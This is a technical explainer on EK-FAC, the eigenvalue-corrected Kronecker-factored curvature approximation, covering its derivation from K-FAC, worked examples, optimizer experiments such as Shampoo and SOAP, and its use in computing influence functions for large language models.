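# EK-FAC: the eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximation of curvature, and its use in estimating the influence of training data

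## Background: why a neural network's curvature has to be approximated

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) is a compact approximation of the matrix that describes how a neural network's training loss curves near the network's current parameters. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* to make training faster. It corrects K-FAC, an older approximation that Martens and Grosse (2015) developed for the same purpose in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) later applied EK-FAC to language models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate which training texts contribute most to a given output.

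Training adjusts a network's parameters, a vector θ of D numbers, to lower a loss L(θ). The loss is the average, over N training examples, of a penalty ℓ(z, θ) for predicting example z badly. The gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss in every direction. The Hessian H, the D × D matrix of second derivatives, gives the rate at which that slope changes. Together they describe the loss after a small step δ:

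L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇Lᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Each eigenvector of H is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction. A tiny step in that direction changes the slope a great deal if the eigenvalue is large, and hardly changes it if the eigenvalue is near zero. The term "curvature matrix" refers to H or any of the matrices used in its place.

### Two uses for the inverse

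The older use of curvature is in training. For a loss ½(100x² + y²) with parameters x and y, gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − 100η at every step. Any η above 0.02 makes x diverge, and any η below that shrinks y by less than 2% a step. Newton's method first multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, which divides the slope in x by 100 and leaves the slope in y unchanged, so it reaches the minimum in one step.

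A neural network's Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, in which case Newton's method may move toward a saddle point, and eigenvalues close to zero, in which case inverting it produces very large steps. Grosse (2022) gives the standard remedies in the lecture slides *Second-Order Optimization*. One is to replace H with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues, and the other, called damping, is to add a small positive number λ to every eigenvalue before inverting. The slope along a direction with eigenvalue ν is then multiplied by 1/(ν + λ), which is at most 1/λ. When ν is much larger than λ, this factor is close to the undamped 1/ν. When ν is much smaller than λ, the factor is close to the constant 1/λ, so the step behaves as in ordinary gradient descent.

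Influence functions need the same inverse to answer a different question: how would the trained model differ if its training data had been slightly different? The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The derivation takes three steps. First, give one example z_m a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z_m, θ), and write θ\*(ε) for the minimiser. The gradient vanishes there:

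∇L(θ\*(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z_m, θ\*(ε)) = 0

Next, differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term becomes H times the speed at which the optimum moves, and the second leaves the gradient on the example:

dθ\*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_m, θ\*)

Last, pick some measurable behaviour f of the model, such as its loss on a query (the input and output under study), and apply the chain rule:

df/dε = −∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_m, θ\*)

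Setting ε = 1/N corresponds to adding one copy of the example, and ε = −1/N to removing one. The formula is easy to check for estimating an average. With ℓ(z, θ) = ½(θ − z)², the optimum θ\* is the mean of the data and H is 1, so the formula predicts that adding a point z_m shifts the mean by (z_m − θ\*)/N. The true shift is (z_m − θ\*)/(N + 1).

The influence formula assumes a unique optimum and an invertible H. Large networks usually have neither, since many parameter settings fit the data equally well and training stops before it converges. Practitioners therefore invert the damped matrix G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian defined below and I is the identity matrix. With this substitution, the formula estimates the proximal Bregman response function, a more local quantity than the effect of retraining. The computationally demanding step is multiplying the inverse of a damped curvature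 matrix by a vector, which the literature calls an inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP) even when the matrix is G.

### The Hessian and its stand-ins

The parameters determine the network's outputs, and the outputs determine the loss. Write uᵢ for the outputs on example i, Jᵢ for their derivatives with respect to θ, and rᵢ and Mᵢ for the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The chain rule then splits the Hessian exactly:

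H = G + R, with G = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ Mᵢ Jᵢ and R = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ ∇²uᵢₖ

G is what the Hessian would be if the outputs were linear in the parameters. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so Mᵢ has no negative eigenvalues, and therefore G has none either.

*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi et al., 2025) works out the Hessian and G for the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem whose simplest version is (1 − x)² + (y − x²)². At x = 0, y = 1, the second derivative in x is −2, while the matching entry of G is +2. The two differ by −4(y − x²), so they agree wherever the nonlinear residual, y − x², is zero.

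In networks, too, the residual R shrinks as the model's predictions approach the training targets, because it contains a factor rᵢ that goes to zero. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) describes two further cases. In very wide networks, the outputs stay almost linear in the parameters throughout training, so R is negligible. In networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, R is zero within each layer's own block of the matrix but can be nonzero in the blocks that link different layers. Outside these cases, R can contribute positive or negative curvature. People who train networks discard it largely for numerical stability, so influence estimates may still need it.

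The Fisher information matrix starts from a different idea. Treat the network as a probability distribution p(y | x, θ) over labels, and ask how far a small step δ moves that distribution. The answer, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is about ½ δᵀFδ, where

F = average over training inputs x of E[∇log p(y | x, θ) ∇log p(y | x, θ)ᵀ], with y drawn from the model itself

Grosse and colleagues call these gradients on sampled labels pseudo-gradients. F equals G whenever Mᵢ does not depend on the label, as is the case for squared error and for the softmax cross-entropy loss that language models use. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, credit Heskes (2000) with the result for squared error, Pascanu and Bengio with classification, and Martens with the general case, in which the outputs are the natural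 parameters of an exponential family. When F equals G, one can estimate G from first derivatives alone, by sampling a label, running backpropagation as if it were the target, and averaging the outer products of the resulting gradients. Martens and Grosse found that one such extra backward pass per batch was enough.

It is tempting to skip the sampling and use the gradients on the true labels, which training computes anyway. The result is the empirical Fisher, and despite its name it is not an estimate of F. For squared error with a single output, the two matrices are

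F = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇uᵢ∇uᵢᵀ and empirical F = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ² ∇uᵢ∇uᵢᵀ

As the fit becomes perfect, F approaches the Hessian and the empirical Fisher approaches zero. Kunstner and colleagues show that F and the empirical Fisher converge at the optimum if the model can represent the true data distribution and has seen enough data for its capacity, conditions they think deep learning rarely meets. The two can differ even more away from the optimum. On the Boston regression dataset, steps rescaled with the empirical Fisher at times pointed almost opposite to those rescaled with F. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, advised using the true Fisher where possible, while granting that the empirical Fisher adds almost no computation. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the empirical Fisher may instead help training by measuring gradient noise and so damping steps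 in noisy directions.

The name EK-FAC specifies the structure of the approximation but not which matrix it approximates. George and colleagues used the empirical Fisher in all their 2018 experiments, while Grosse and colleagues sample labels from the model. Sampling looks clearly right for influence estimation, because the curvature is computed at the end of training, where the residuals tend to be smallest. If the empirical Fisher shrinks towards zero, the damping term λ dominates the inverse, and the influence score approaches a plain dot product of two gradients. A language model never fits its corpus perfectly, so this would happen only partially, but it would still distort the scores.

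### How large the matrix is

For a network of realistic size, none of these matrices fits in a computer's memory. A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which is small by current standards, has a million weights. Its curvature block has a million rows and a million columns, or 10¹² entries, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting the block by standard methods takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations.

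Iterative solvers avoid forming the matrix, but each IHVP takes many steps, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Keeping only the diagonal, one number per parameter, takes little computation but discards every interaction between parameters. K-FAC is a middle ground between these approaches. Heskes proposed its central approximation in 2000, and Martens and Grosse developed it into a practical training algorithm in 2015.

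### Building K-FAC

K-FAC relies on the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from two small ones. A ⊗ B is A with each entry replaced by that entry times B. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), then A ⊗ B has block rows (B, 2B) and (3B, 4B). Two identities let K-FAC compute with only the small matrices. The first is that the inverse of A ⊗ B is A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹. The second is that (A ⊗ B) vec(V) = vec(B V Aᵀ), where vec(V) is the matrix V with its columns stacked into one vector.

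The construction begins by ignoring curvature between layers, which leaves one block of G per layer. The discarded blocks measure how similarly the parameters of two layers change the network's outputs. These blocks were not small in Martens and Grosse's example network, but the *inverse* of the matrix, which the update uses, was roughly block-diagonal. They also built a more accurate version that keeps the links between neighbouring layers in the inverse, but influence work has mostly used the simpler one.

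Now take a single layer. It receives inputs a and computes s = Wa, where W is its weight matrix. (A constant 1 appended to a takes care of the biases.) Let g be the pseudo-gradient at the layer's outputs s. Backpropagation gives the gradient for the weights as the outer product g aᵀ, and stacking its columns gives a ⊗ g. The layer's block of G is therefore

E[(a ⊗ g)(a ⊗ g)ᵀ] = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ]

Up to here the algebra is exact. The second approximation treats a and g as statistically independent, so that the average of the product becomes a product of averages:

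E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ S

A contains the second moments of the layer's inputs, and S contains those of the gradients at its outputs. For the layer above, each is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, so K-FAC stores two million numbers instead of 10¹². For a network of three such layers, Grosse's slides give 9 trillion entries for the full matrix, 3 trillion for the layer blocks and 6 million for K-FAC. To apply the inverse to a vector, one reshapes the vector into a matrix V of the same shape as W and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹. The two inversions take around 2 × 10⁹ operations, and when estimating influence one performs them only once for all queries.

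Damping spoils this neat picture a little. A ⊗ S + λI is in general no longer a single Kronecker product, so inverting the two factors separately no longer gives its inverse. Martens and Grosse got round this by adding a share of the damping to each factor:

(A + π√λ I) ⊗ (S + (1/π)√λ I)

Here π is a positive number that balances the two factors. Multiplying out gives the desired matrix plus two unwanted cross terms. They reported that networks often trained better with this version than with exact damping, though they did not fully know why. The approximation is acceptable in training if it works, but it is harder to justify in influence estimation, where λ is part of the definition of the quantity being estimated.

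### What the independence assumption discards

Dangel and colleagues show that the Kronecker form is exact for linear regression with squared error, where G is the Kronecker product of the inputs' second-moment matrix and the identity. The sampled errors have the same spread whatever the input, so treating them as independent of the inputs loses no accuracy. In a deep network, the inputs to a layer and the gradients at its outputs come from the same example, so the independence assumption usually doesn't hold.

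A layer with a single weight can show the error. Suppose the input a is 2 and the gradient g has magnitude 2 on half the examples, and both are zero on the other half. The true curvature is the average of a²g², which is 8. If instead the gradient is zero whenever the input is 2, and has magnitude 2 whenever the input is zero, the true curvature is 0. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of g². Both averages are 2 in each case, so K-FAC returns 4 both times.

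Martens and Grosse showed that the error for any two weights in a layer is a sum of third- and fourth-order cumulants, which measure interactions among several variables that pairwise correlations cannot account for. These cumulants vanish if the inputs and gradients are jointly Gaussian, but Martens and Grosse knew of no reason why they should be. In a small digit classifier with 20 units per hidden layer, the error summed over all pairs of weights in the middle four layers was 2,894, against an upper bound of 4,135 computed from the cumulants. The cumulants are therefore a fair guide to the size of the error, though neither figure gives it as a fraction of the true matrix. Martens and Grosse called the assumption a major approximation that was unlikely to become exact under any realistic conditions, but they judged it fairly accurate in practice and found that it captured the coarse structure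 of the Fisher matrix in their example network.

Much of K-FAC's error is in the eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue of A ⊗ S is the product of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of S, and Hong and colleagues point out that these products generally differ from the true second moment of the gradient along the corresponding eigenvector. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures those second moments directly. In the one-weight example, this would give the correct values of 8 and 0.

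## How EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues

Multiplying a gradient by an inverse curvature matrix amounts to a rotation, a rescaling and a rotation back, and George and colleagues used this breakdown to locate K-FAC's error. A layer's block of G factors as UΣUᵀ, where the columns of U are its eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix Σ holds its eigenvalues. The inverse applied to a gradient ∇ is therefore

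UΣ⁻¹Uᵀ∇

From right to left, Uᵀ rotates the gradient into the coordinates of the eigenvectors, Σ⁻¹ divides each coordinate by its eigenvalue, and U rotates the result back. Because the block is the average of ∇∇ᵀ, each eigenvalue is the average squared size (the second moment) of the gradient along its eigenvector. The usual approximations keep these three steps but change either the axes or the numbers they divide by.

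| Method | Axes | Divides the gradient along each axis by |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | Eigenvectors of the block | Second moment along the axis |
| Diagonal | Individual parameters | Second moment along the axis |
| K-FAC | Kronecker eigenbasis, Q_A ⊗ Q_S | An eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S |
| EK-FAC | Kronecker eigenbasis, Q_A ⊗ Q_S | Second moment along the axis |

George and colleagues compared the Kronecker eigenbasis with parameter coordinates on 250 parameters from a small network trained on handwritten digits. The gradient's components were far less correlated in the eigenbasis, so a diagonal rescaling loses less there.

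### The corrected eigenvalues

EK-FAC's eigenvalues are the entries of a diagonal matrix Λ:

Λᵢᵢ = E[((Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀ∇)ᵢ²]

The approximation to the layer's block is then (Q_A ⊗ Q_S) Λ (Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀ.

Each axis pairs an eigenvector q of A with an eigenvector p of S. If the layer uses its weights once per example, the gradient is a ⊗ g, and its coordinate along that axis is (qᵀa)(pᵀg). The two methods assign the axis these eigenvalues:

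K-FAC: E[(qᵀa)²] · E[(pᵀg)²]

EK-FAC: E[(qᵀa)² (pᵀg)²]

In EK-FAC, the independence assumption affects only the choice of axes.

EK-FAC's extra freedom requires more memory. For a layer with n inputs and p outputs, K-FAC's eigenvalues have n + p degrees of freedom and EK-FAC's have n × p, as Bae, Zhang and Grosse (2018) point out in *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient*. For the million-weight layer in the previous section, that is 2,000 for K-FAC and a million for EK-FAC. Storing Λ and the two eigenvector matrices takes three million numbers in total, far fewer than the 10¹² entries of the full block.

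To apply the inverse, one reshapes the gradient into a matrix V, computes Q_SᵀVQ_A, divides each entry by the sum of λ and the matching entry of Λ, and multiplies by Q_S on the left and Q_Aᵀ on the right. Damping is exact because adding λI to the whole matrix adds λ to every eigenvalue. This avoids the cross terms that Martens and Grosse accepted when they damped the two factors separately.

### A worked example

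Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and two equally likely data points. The first has input a = (2, 0) and output gradient g = (1, 0). The second has a = (0, 1) and g = (0, 3). The gradients a ⊗ g are (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3), so the true block is

diag(2, 0, 0, 4.5)

K-FAC computes A = diag(2, 0.5) and S = diag(0.5, 4.5), whose Kronecker product is

diag(1, 9, 0.25, 2.25)

K-FAC's estimate is worst for the second entry, which belongs to the weight from the first input to the second output. This weight has zero gradient on every data point, because the first input and the gradient at the second output are never both nonzero. K-FAC's total error in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is 9.3. A matrix of zeros would have a smaller error of 4.9, the norm of the true block.

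The eigenvectors of A and S are the coordinate axes, so EK-FAC measures the second moment of each coordinate and recovers the true block exactly. With damping λ = 0.5, the inverses along the four axes are as follows.

| Axis | True block and EK-FAC | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

K-FAC makes the component along the second direction 19 times too small and the component along the fourth nearly twice as large as it should be. The example overstates the benefit of EK-FAC because the true eigenvectors lie along the Kronecker axes. In a real network they generally don't, so correcting the eigenvalues removes only part of the error.

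### Optimality in Frobenius norm

Among all matrices that are diagonal in the Kronecker eigenbasis, EK-FAC's is the closest to the true block in Frobenius norm. The proof is short. Write Q for Q_A ⊗ Q_S, let D be any diagonal matrix, and let M = QᵀGQ be the layer's block expressed in the new axes. Rotation leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged, so

‖G − QDQᵀ‖² = ‖M − D‖² = Σᵢ (Mᵢᵢ − Dᵢᵢ)² + Σ_{i≠j} Mᵢⱼ²

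The choice of D affects only the first sum, which is zero when Dᵢᵢ = Mᵢᵢ = E[(Qᵀ∇)ᵢ²], the definition of Λᵢᵢ. K-FAC also uses a diagonal matrix in this basis, so EK-FAC is never further from G than K-FAC is. Their squared errors differ by the sum of the squared corrections to the eigenvalues.

Because EK-FAC measures the second moments directly, the entries of Λ add up to the trace of the true block, as Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Eigenvalue-corrected Natural Gradient Based on a New Approximation*. In the worked example, the sum and the trace are both 6.5, while K-FAC's trace is 12.5. For the same reason, every entry of Λ lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the true block, whereas K-FAC's value of 9 is twice the largest. Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues (2025), in *Purifying Shampoo*, use this bound on the entries of Λ to explain why corrected eigenvalues give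 updates of a sensible size.

A closer approximation to G does not necessarily bring the preconditioned gradient closer to G⁻¹∇, as George and colleagues note in a footnote. Eschenhagen and colleagues give the same warning for inverse roots. The Frobenius norm measures absolute error, so mistaking an eigenvalue of 100 for 110 counts far more than mistaking 0.01 for 0.1. After inversion, the first mistake hardly matters, but the second makes the result ten times too small.

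The diagonal matrix closest to the true block does not always have the inverse closest to the true inverse. Suppose that in the chosen axes the true block has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). The best diagonal approximation is the identity, whose inverse has 1s on the diagonal, while the true inverse has 2.78 there. A diagonal matrix with entries of 0.36 is further from the true block, but its inverse is closer to the true inverse. For any symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, the diagonal entries of the inverse are at least as large as the inverses of the diagonal entries. EK-FAC can therefore understate the damped inverse along its own axes, but it cannot overstate it.

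The theorem concerns G, but training and influence estimation both use the inverse. K-FAC's inverse could be better than EK-FAC's, but only by luck, because K-FAC doesn't choose its eigenvalues to suit the inverse. Experiments are needed to show whether EK-FAC improves training or influence estimation.

### The training algorithm

When EK-FAC serves as an optimizer, the parameters move at every step, so all three ingredients (Q_A, Q_S and Λ) go out of date. Refreshing the eigenvectors takes an eigendecomposition of A and S, which is expensive. Refreshing Λ takes only a few matrix multiplications. George and colleagues' algorithm exploits the difference:

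1. Every n batches, compute A and S for each layer from the current batch and find their eigenvectors.
2. At every batch, rotate the individual gradients into the current eigenbasis and average their squares to get a new Λ.
3. Rotate the batch's average gradient into the eigenbasis, divide each coordinate by Λᵢᵢ + λ, rotate back, and take a step of size η in the downhill direction.

K-FAC has no equivalent of the second step. Between refreshes, its usual implementation keeps the old inverses of A and S, eigenvalues included.

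A variant called EKFAC-ra keeps a running average of Λ over many batches. In the experiments, it averaged the square of each batch's mean gradient instead of the squares of the individual gradients. If noise dominates the gradients, this makes the values about B times smaller, where B is the batch size. Tuning the learning rate and damping can compensate for this in training, but the values would need correcting to serve as estimates of the curvature itself.

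### The 2018 experiments

George and colleagues first trained an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the MNIST handwritten digits. The encoder had layers of 1,000, 500, 250 and 30 units, and the decoder mirrored it. They refreshed the inverses or eigenvectors every 50 or 100 updates and tuned each method's settings to minimize training loss. Both EK-FAC variants reduced the training loss faster per pass through the data than K-FAC, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In wall-clock time, the basic version was as fast as K-FAC and the running-average variant was faster. On validation data, EK-FAC and K-FAC performed equally well. The results were sensitive to the learning rate and the damping.

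George and colleagues then varied how often each method refreshed its matrices. K-FAC made better progress per pass over the data when it recomputed its inverses at every update than when it recomputed them rarely, but it took much longer to run. As refreshes became rarer, EK-FAC lost less performance than K-FAC did. To find out why, they computed the eigenbasis once at the start of training and froze it. They then compared each method's eigenvalues with those of the true empirical Fisher for the auto-encoder's fourth layer, which was small enough for an exact calculation. K-FAC's eigenvalues soon drifted far from the true ones, while EK-FAC's stayed much closer.

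This test is good evidence that updates of Λ, which take little compute, keep the eigenvalues current. It is weaker evidence for the correction itself, because K-FAC's error here comes both from using old eigenvalues and from requiring them to be products of the Kronecker factors' eigenvalues. The test also compares only the lists of eigenvalues, so it doesn't check whether each eigenvalue is matched to the right direction.

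The larger tests used two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On VGG11, with batches of 500 images and refreshes every 500 iterations, EK-FAC made faster progress per pass than K-FAC and SGD, and the running-average variant was also somewhat faster in wall-clock time. With batches of 200, K-FAC caught up in wall-clock time, and EK-FAC's advantage per pass shrank as the batches got smaller. George and colleagues suggested that refreshing K-FAC's matrices took little enough computation on such a small network to be done often within each pass. On ResNet-34, a deeper network, EK-FAC was faster than K-FAC and SGD by both measures, and its gain over K-FAC held across batch sizes.

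The CIFAR-10 training curves show, at each point, whichever hyperparameter setting had the lowest loss by then, so they represent the best achievable result for each budget rather than the result of a single run. The experiments support EK-FAC mainly where K-FAC would otherwise use stale matrices.

### Bayesian networks and a different basis

Within months of EK-FAC's publication, Bae, Zhang and Grosse adapted it to Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single setting. Their method, noisy EK-FAC, uses a Gaussian whose covariance is proportional to the inverse of the damped curvature matrix. The weights therefore vary more in directions with little curvature, which the data barely constrain, and an error in an eigenvalue makes the model's uncertainty inaccurate.

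On ten standard regression datasets, noisy EK-FAC gave a higher average test log-likelihood than noisy K-FAC on nine, though several of the margins were within the reported error. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or batch normalisation, noisy EK-FAC reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for noisy K-FAC. With both techniques, the gap narrowed to 92.2% against 92.0%.

Bae and colleagues also found that the measured second moments were unstable in their regression experiments, where some batches held only ten examples, and they had to reset Λ to K-FAC's eigenvalues every 50 iterations. Λ has one number per weight, so it needs more data to estimate than K-FAC's two short lists of eigenvalues. This is less of a problem for influence estimation, because the parameters stay fixed and one can average over as many examples as the available compute allows.

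Gao and colleagues changed the axes instead. Their trace-restricted variant, TEKFAC, takes its eigenvectors from weighted versions of the two factors:

E[‖g‖² aaᵀ] and E[‖a‖² ggᵀ]

An example now counts for more in the input factor when its output gradient is large, and for more in the gradient factor when its input is large. The axes therefore reflect some of the dependence between a and g that K-FAC ignores. TEKFAC then measures second moments along those axes, as EK-FAC does, and the same proof shows that these values are optimal for the chosen axes.

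On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-20 reached 77.0% test accuracy with TEKFAC and 74.0% with EK-FAC. The same weighted factors without any eigenvalue correction reached 76.7%, so most of TEKFAC's gain over EK-FAC came from something other than the correction. The new axes may explain it, and so may the damping, since TEKFAC and its uncorrected version both adjusted λ automatically in these networks. EK-FAC was also not always a strong baseline. With ResNet-20, it finished slightly behind plain SGD with momentum on CIFAR-10 and further behind on a dataset of house numbers.

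### Adam in the eigenbasis

George and colleagues suggested running other diagonal methods, such as Adam, in the Kronecker eigenbasis, but left this to future work. Adam, the standard optimizer for neural networks, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. The idea was eventually adopted through Shampoo, an optimizer that Gupta, Koren and Singer introduced in 2018. Shampoo's two factors are running averages of VVᵀ and VᵀV, where V is a layer's gradient matrix. For a single example, V is gaᵀ, and the factors are exactly the weighted ones that TEKFAC uses.

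Anil and colleagues described an eigenvalue-corrected Shampoo in an appendix in 2020, but reported that unpublished experiments had shown no improvement. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) tested nearly the same algorithm in *SOAP* and found a large improvement. On language models of 360 and 660 million parameters, with batches of two million tokens, SOAP needed at least 40% fewer iterations and 35% less time than AdamW, the usual form of Adam. It reduced both by about 20% relative to Shampoo. SOAP differs from EK-FAC in its factors and in dividing by the square root of the second moment, but both methods measure second moments along Kronecker axes.

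Vyas and colleagues also prove that an idealised Shampoo is the same as running Adafactor in Shampoo's eigenbasis. Adafactor is a memory-saving relative of Adam that keeps only the row and column totals of the squared gradients and multiplies them together, so its second moments are products, as K-FAC's eigenvalues are. Switching from Adafactor to Adam removes the restriction to products, but this made very little difference in their experiments. The gain seemed to depend more on how often the matrices were refreshed. When both methods refreshed them at every step, SOAP and Shampoo performed about equally well, and Shampoo fell behind as refreshes became rarer.

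For these language models, then, keeping the eigenvalues current seems to have mattered more than removing the requirement that they be products of the factors' eigenvalues. Influence estimation uses one fixed set of parameters, so the eigenvalues don't become outdated, and SOAP's speed is only weak evidence that Λ improves influence scores. *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) proves that idealised SOAP and Shampoo are equivalent if the gradients' second-moment matrix is exactly a Kronecker product, so the correction can help only to the extent that the matrix departs from that form.

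The version of Shampoo that won a track of the AlgoPerf optimizer competition relied on a workaround called "grafting", which rescales each layer's update to the length Adam would have given it. Eschenhagen and colleagues argued that grafting compensates for stale and badly scaled eigenvalues, and showed that using corrected eigenvalues and updating them at every step makes it unnecessary. On a task of reconstructing MRI scans, the corrected version reached the target in about 2,500 steps, against 4,300 with grafting. For an image classifier trained on ImageNet, it took 5% fewer steps but no less time. In another image task, though, Shampoo with product eigenvalues also matched grafting once those eigenvalues were up to date and correctly scaled.

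Stale eigenvectors turned out to be a separate problem. In one of Eschenhagen and colleagues' experiments, computing the eigenvectors only once, at the start, still gave a final training loss of about 0.12, against 0.3 for AdamW. Keeping the eigenvectors accurate during the first tenth of training lowered the loss to about 0.04, while keeping them accurate only during the last tenth made no difference.

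Another problem with a running average of Λ is that it mixes measurements from different coordinate systems when the axes turn. Eschenhagen and colleagues derived an approximate correction that rotates the old values into the new axes, but found that it made performance slightly worse. *SS-ESOAP* (2026), which adapts SOAP to networks that solve physics equations, also argues against rotating the old values, on the grounds that it makes step sizes unstable when the main directions shift a lot.

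Outdated eigenvectors can make training diverge at larger scale. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained language models with batches of many millions of tokens. The standard SOAP code refreshes its eigenvectors only occasionally and leaves the current gradient out of the calculation. This caused temporary spikes in the loss of a 621-million-parameter model and made the training of an 8-billion-parameter model diverge. Refreshing at every step solved the problem only when the calculation also included the current gradient.

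Fitting the two factors differently further improved stability. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) describes the method, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025. It chooses the factors that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two Gaussians, one with the true second-moment matrix as its covariance and the other with the Kronecker product. This divergence contains the inverse of the approximation, so it penalises underestimates of small eigenvalues that would have little effect on the Frobenius norm. With the axes fixed, minimising the divergence over the eigenvalues again gives Λ. The measured second moments are therefore optimal under both the Frobenius norm and this divergence, although neither compares the inverses directly.

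With both changes, SOAP stably trained a 30-billion-parameter model. Khona and colleagues report that it outperformed AdamW and kept a slight lead over Muon, an optimizer that stores no second moments and needs much less memory.

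## How EK-FAC is used to estimate the influence of training data

An influence score is the product of the query gradient, the inverse of the damped curvature matrix, and the gradient of a training example. Researchers usually have a handful of queries and millions of training examples, so they apply the inverse to the query gradient first. This takes one inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP) per query, and the score for each training example is then the dot product of the result with that example's gradient.

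Koh and Liang computed the IHVP with LiSSA, an iterative method that Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan published in 2017. To find (G + λI)⁻¹v for a query gradient v, LiSSA starts from r₀ = v and repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) rⱼ₋₁

Here G̃ is an estimate of G from a small batch, and α is a constant small enough to stop the sequence from diverging. As j grows, αrⱼ approaches the answer. Accurate results often need thousands of steps.

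Directions with low curvature cause the delay. Ignoring batching noise, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with damped eigenvalue c by 1 − αc, where α is normally at most one over the largest damped eigenvalue. Even with α at that maximum, the result in a direction with a thousandth of the largest curvature is still 37% short after 1,000 steps. Each new query changes v, so the whole run has to be repeated.

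With EK-FAC, most of the work happens once per model, when Grosse and colleagues fit Q_A, Q_S and Λ for each layer. For each query they then need only the rotation, division and rotation back from the previous section:

Q_S [(Q_SᵀVQ_A) ⊘ (Λ + λ)] Q_Aᵀ

Here V is the query's gradient, with one row per output and one column per input, and ⊘ means entry-by-entry division. The four matrix multiplications take about as much computation as backpropagation through the layer if the batch size is close to the layer's width.

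In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed the alternatives on a tiny language model with 1.6 million parameters. They scored 500 training examples for each of ten queries and used conjugate gradient, another iterative solver, as the reference.

| Method | Rank correlation with conjugate gradient | Set-up time | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
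| Conjugate gradient | (reference) | none | 15 minutes |
| LiSSA | 0.52 | none | 75 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 70 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.22 | none | 5.8 seconds |

By these figures, EK-FAC overtakes LiSSA at the first query and conjugate gradient at the fifth. EK-FAC's ranking was closer to the reference than LiSSA's, but its correlation of 0.61 means that many examples were still in a different order.

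### Fitting EK-FAC to a language model

Grosse and colleagues split each query into a prompt and a completion, and take f to be the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. A training sequence has positive influence if adding it would make the completion more likely.

To fit the curvature, they feed real text into the model and, at each position, sample a label from the model's prediction for the next token (a word or part of a word). They use the sampled labels only to compute the pseudo-gradients and never feed them back as input. The loss has to be summed over tokens rather than averaged, because otherwise the Fisher matrix would not equal G.

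Grosse and colleagues fit only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and treat the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, as fixed. The MLP layers hold most of a transformer's parameters, and earlier work had located factual knowledge there, but they accept that this probably misses some influence. In Bao and colleagues' small model, attention held 25% of the analysed parameters and contributed 14.5% of the influence. Leaving it out lowered the correlation with conjugate gradient from 0.61 to 0.52. Bao and colleagues consider this loss acceptable for large models, but it is as big as the gap between EK-FAC and LiSSA.

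Transformers also break an assumption behind the original K-FAC. A layer applies the same weights to every token, so its gradient for a sequence of T tokens is a sum of outer products:

a₁ ⊗ g₁ + a₂ ⊗ g₂ + … + a_T ⊗ g_T

The second moment of the sum is T times that of a single term if the terms are independent, and T² times if they are identical. With the 512-token sequences that Grosse and colleagues used, the two cases differ by a factor of 512. No single rescaling would fix this, because the correlation between tokens probably varies by direction. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammatical roles might be nearly independent from token to token, while directions related to a text's topic would be correlated throughout it.

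Their solution is to compute A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measure Λ on the full gradients, summed over tokens. The eigenvalues therefore account for correlations between tokens, although the axes do not. For language models, this is a reason to use EK-FAC over K-FAC that did not apply to the fully connected networks of the previous section.

For damping, they set each layer's λ to 0.1 times m, the mean of its Λ. The inverse therefore multiplies a direction of zero curvature by 1/(0.1m) and a direction of average curvature by 1/(1.1m), a ratio of 11. The rule adapts to the scale of each layer, but the factor of 0.1 is a convention, and a different factor would change the scores.

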